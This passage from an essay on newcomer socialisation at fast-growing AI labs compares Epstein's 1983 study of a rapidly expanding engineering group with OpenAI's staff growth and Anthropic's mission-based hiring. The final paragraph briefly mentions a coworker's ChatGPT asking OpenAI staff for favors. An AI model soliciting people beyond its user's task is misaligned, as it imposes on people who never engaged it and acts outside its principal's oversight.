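These distinctions fit the published accounts, but those accounts include no comparison of newcomers who had read a guide with those who had not. Researchers who write guides are also likely to think guides help.

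### When most colleagues are new

Newcomers can learn from insiders only if there are enough insiders. In *Socialization practices and their consequences*, Epstein (1983) studied the main engineering group of a computer company that had grown by more than 20% a year for six years. She interviewed 13 supervisors about how they received new engineers. They described a place much like OpenAI in French-Owen's account, with little structure, much individual freedom and an expectation that people would find things out for themselves. Ten of the 12 supervisors who discussed career levels said that people learned about the levels "by osmosis" or by asking.

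Rapid growth disrupted even simple introductions. One supervisor told Epstein about a man who arrived for his first day and found that the person who had hired him was no longer there. She concluded that the people teaching newcomers were probably fairly new themselves, and that jobs changed too quickly for anyone to follow a predecessor's path.

OpenAI roughly tripled its staff in the one year French-Owen worked there, which would take about six years at 20% annual growth. If nobody leaves, 20% growth brings in one newcomer for every five existing employees. When 70% of the staff have been there for less than a year, each longer-serving employee has more than two newcomers to help.

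Epstein thought that uncertainty about promotion need not make people anxious in such a company, because everyone shared it and there were plenty of openings. Van Maanen and Schein had predicted otherwise. But she had interviewed supervisors, whose own careers had gone well, and not newcomers. One supervisor said that many people failed and that "it's our fault", since more supervision might have helped.

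The company relied heavily on hiring people who already fit. One supervisor claimed that he could always recognize a colleague on an airplane. Dario Amodei's preference for recruits who share Anthropic's mission follows similar reasoning, since people who already agree need less teaching. But a newcomer who agrees with the mission still has to learn how long to wait for comments on a draft. And if everyone arrives with the same assumptions, nobody may notice when one is wrong.

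Newcomers who have few insiders to ask will ask one another, and they may pass on the norms of their previous employers. If most of a new team at OpenAI came from Google, for example, a graduate who joins it could learn Google's habits and mistake them for OpenAI's. A graduate on another team might learn the habits of a startup. If both published accounts of working at OpenAI, the accounts could disagree even though each accurately described what its writer saw.

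Years at a lab may not help much with the newest norms. When a coworker's ChatGPT began asking people at OpenAI for favors, the situation was new to everyone, from Brockman to the latest hire. A researcher in her third month could find it as annoying as Brockman did, and her reaction would help shape what became normal.
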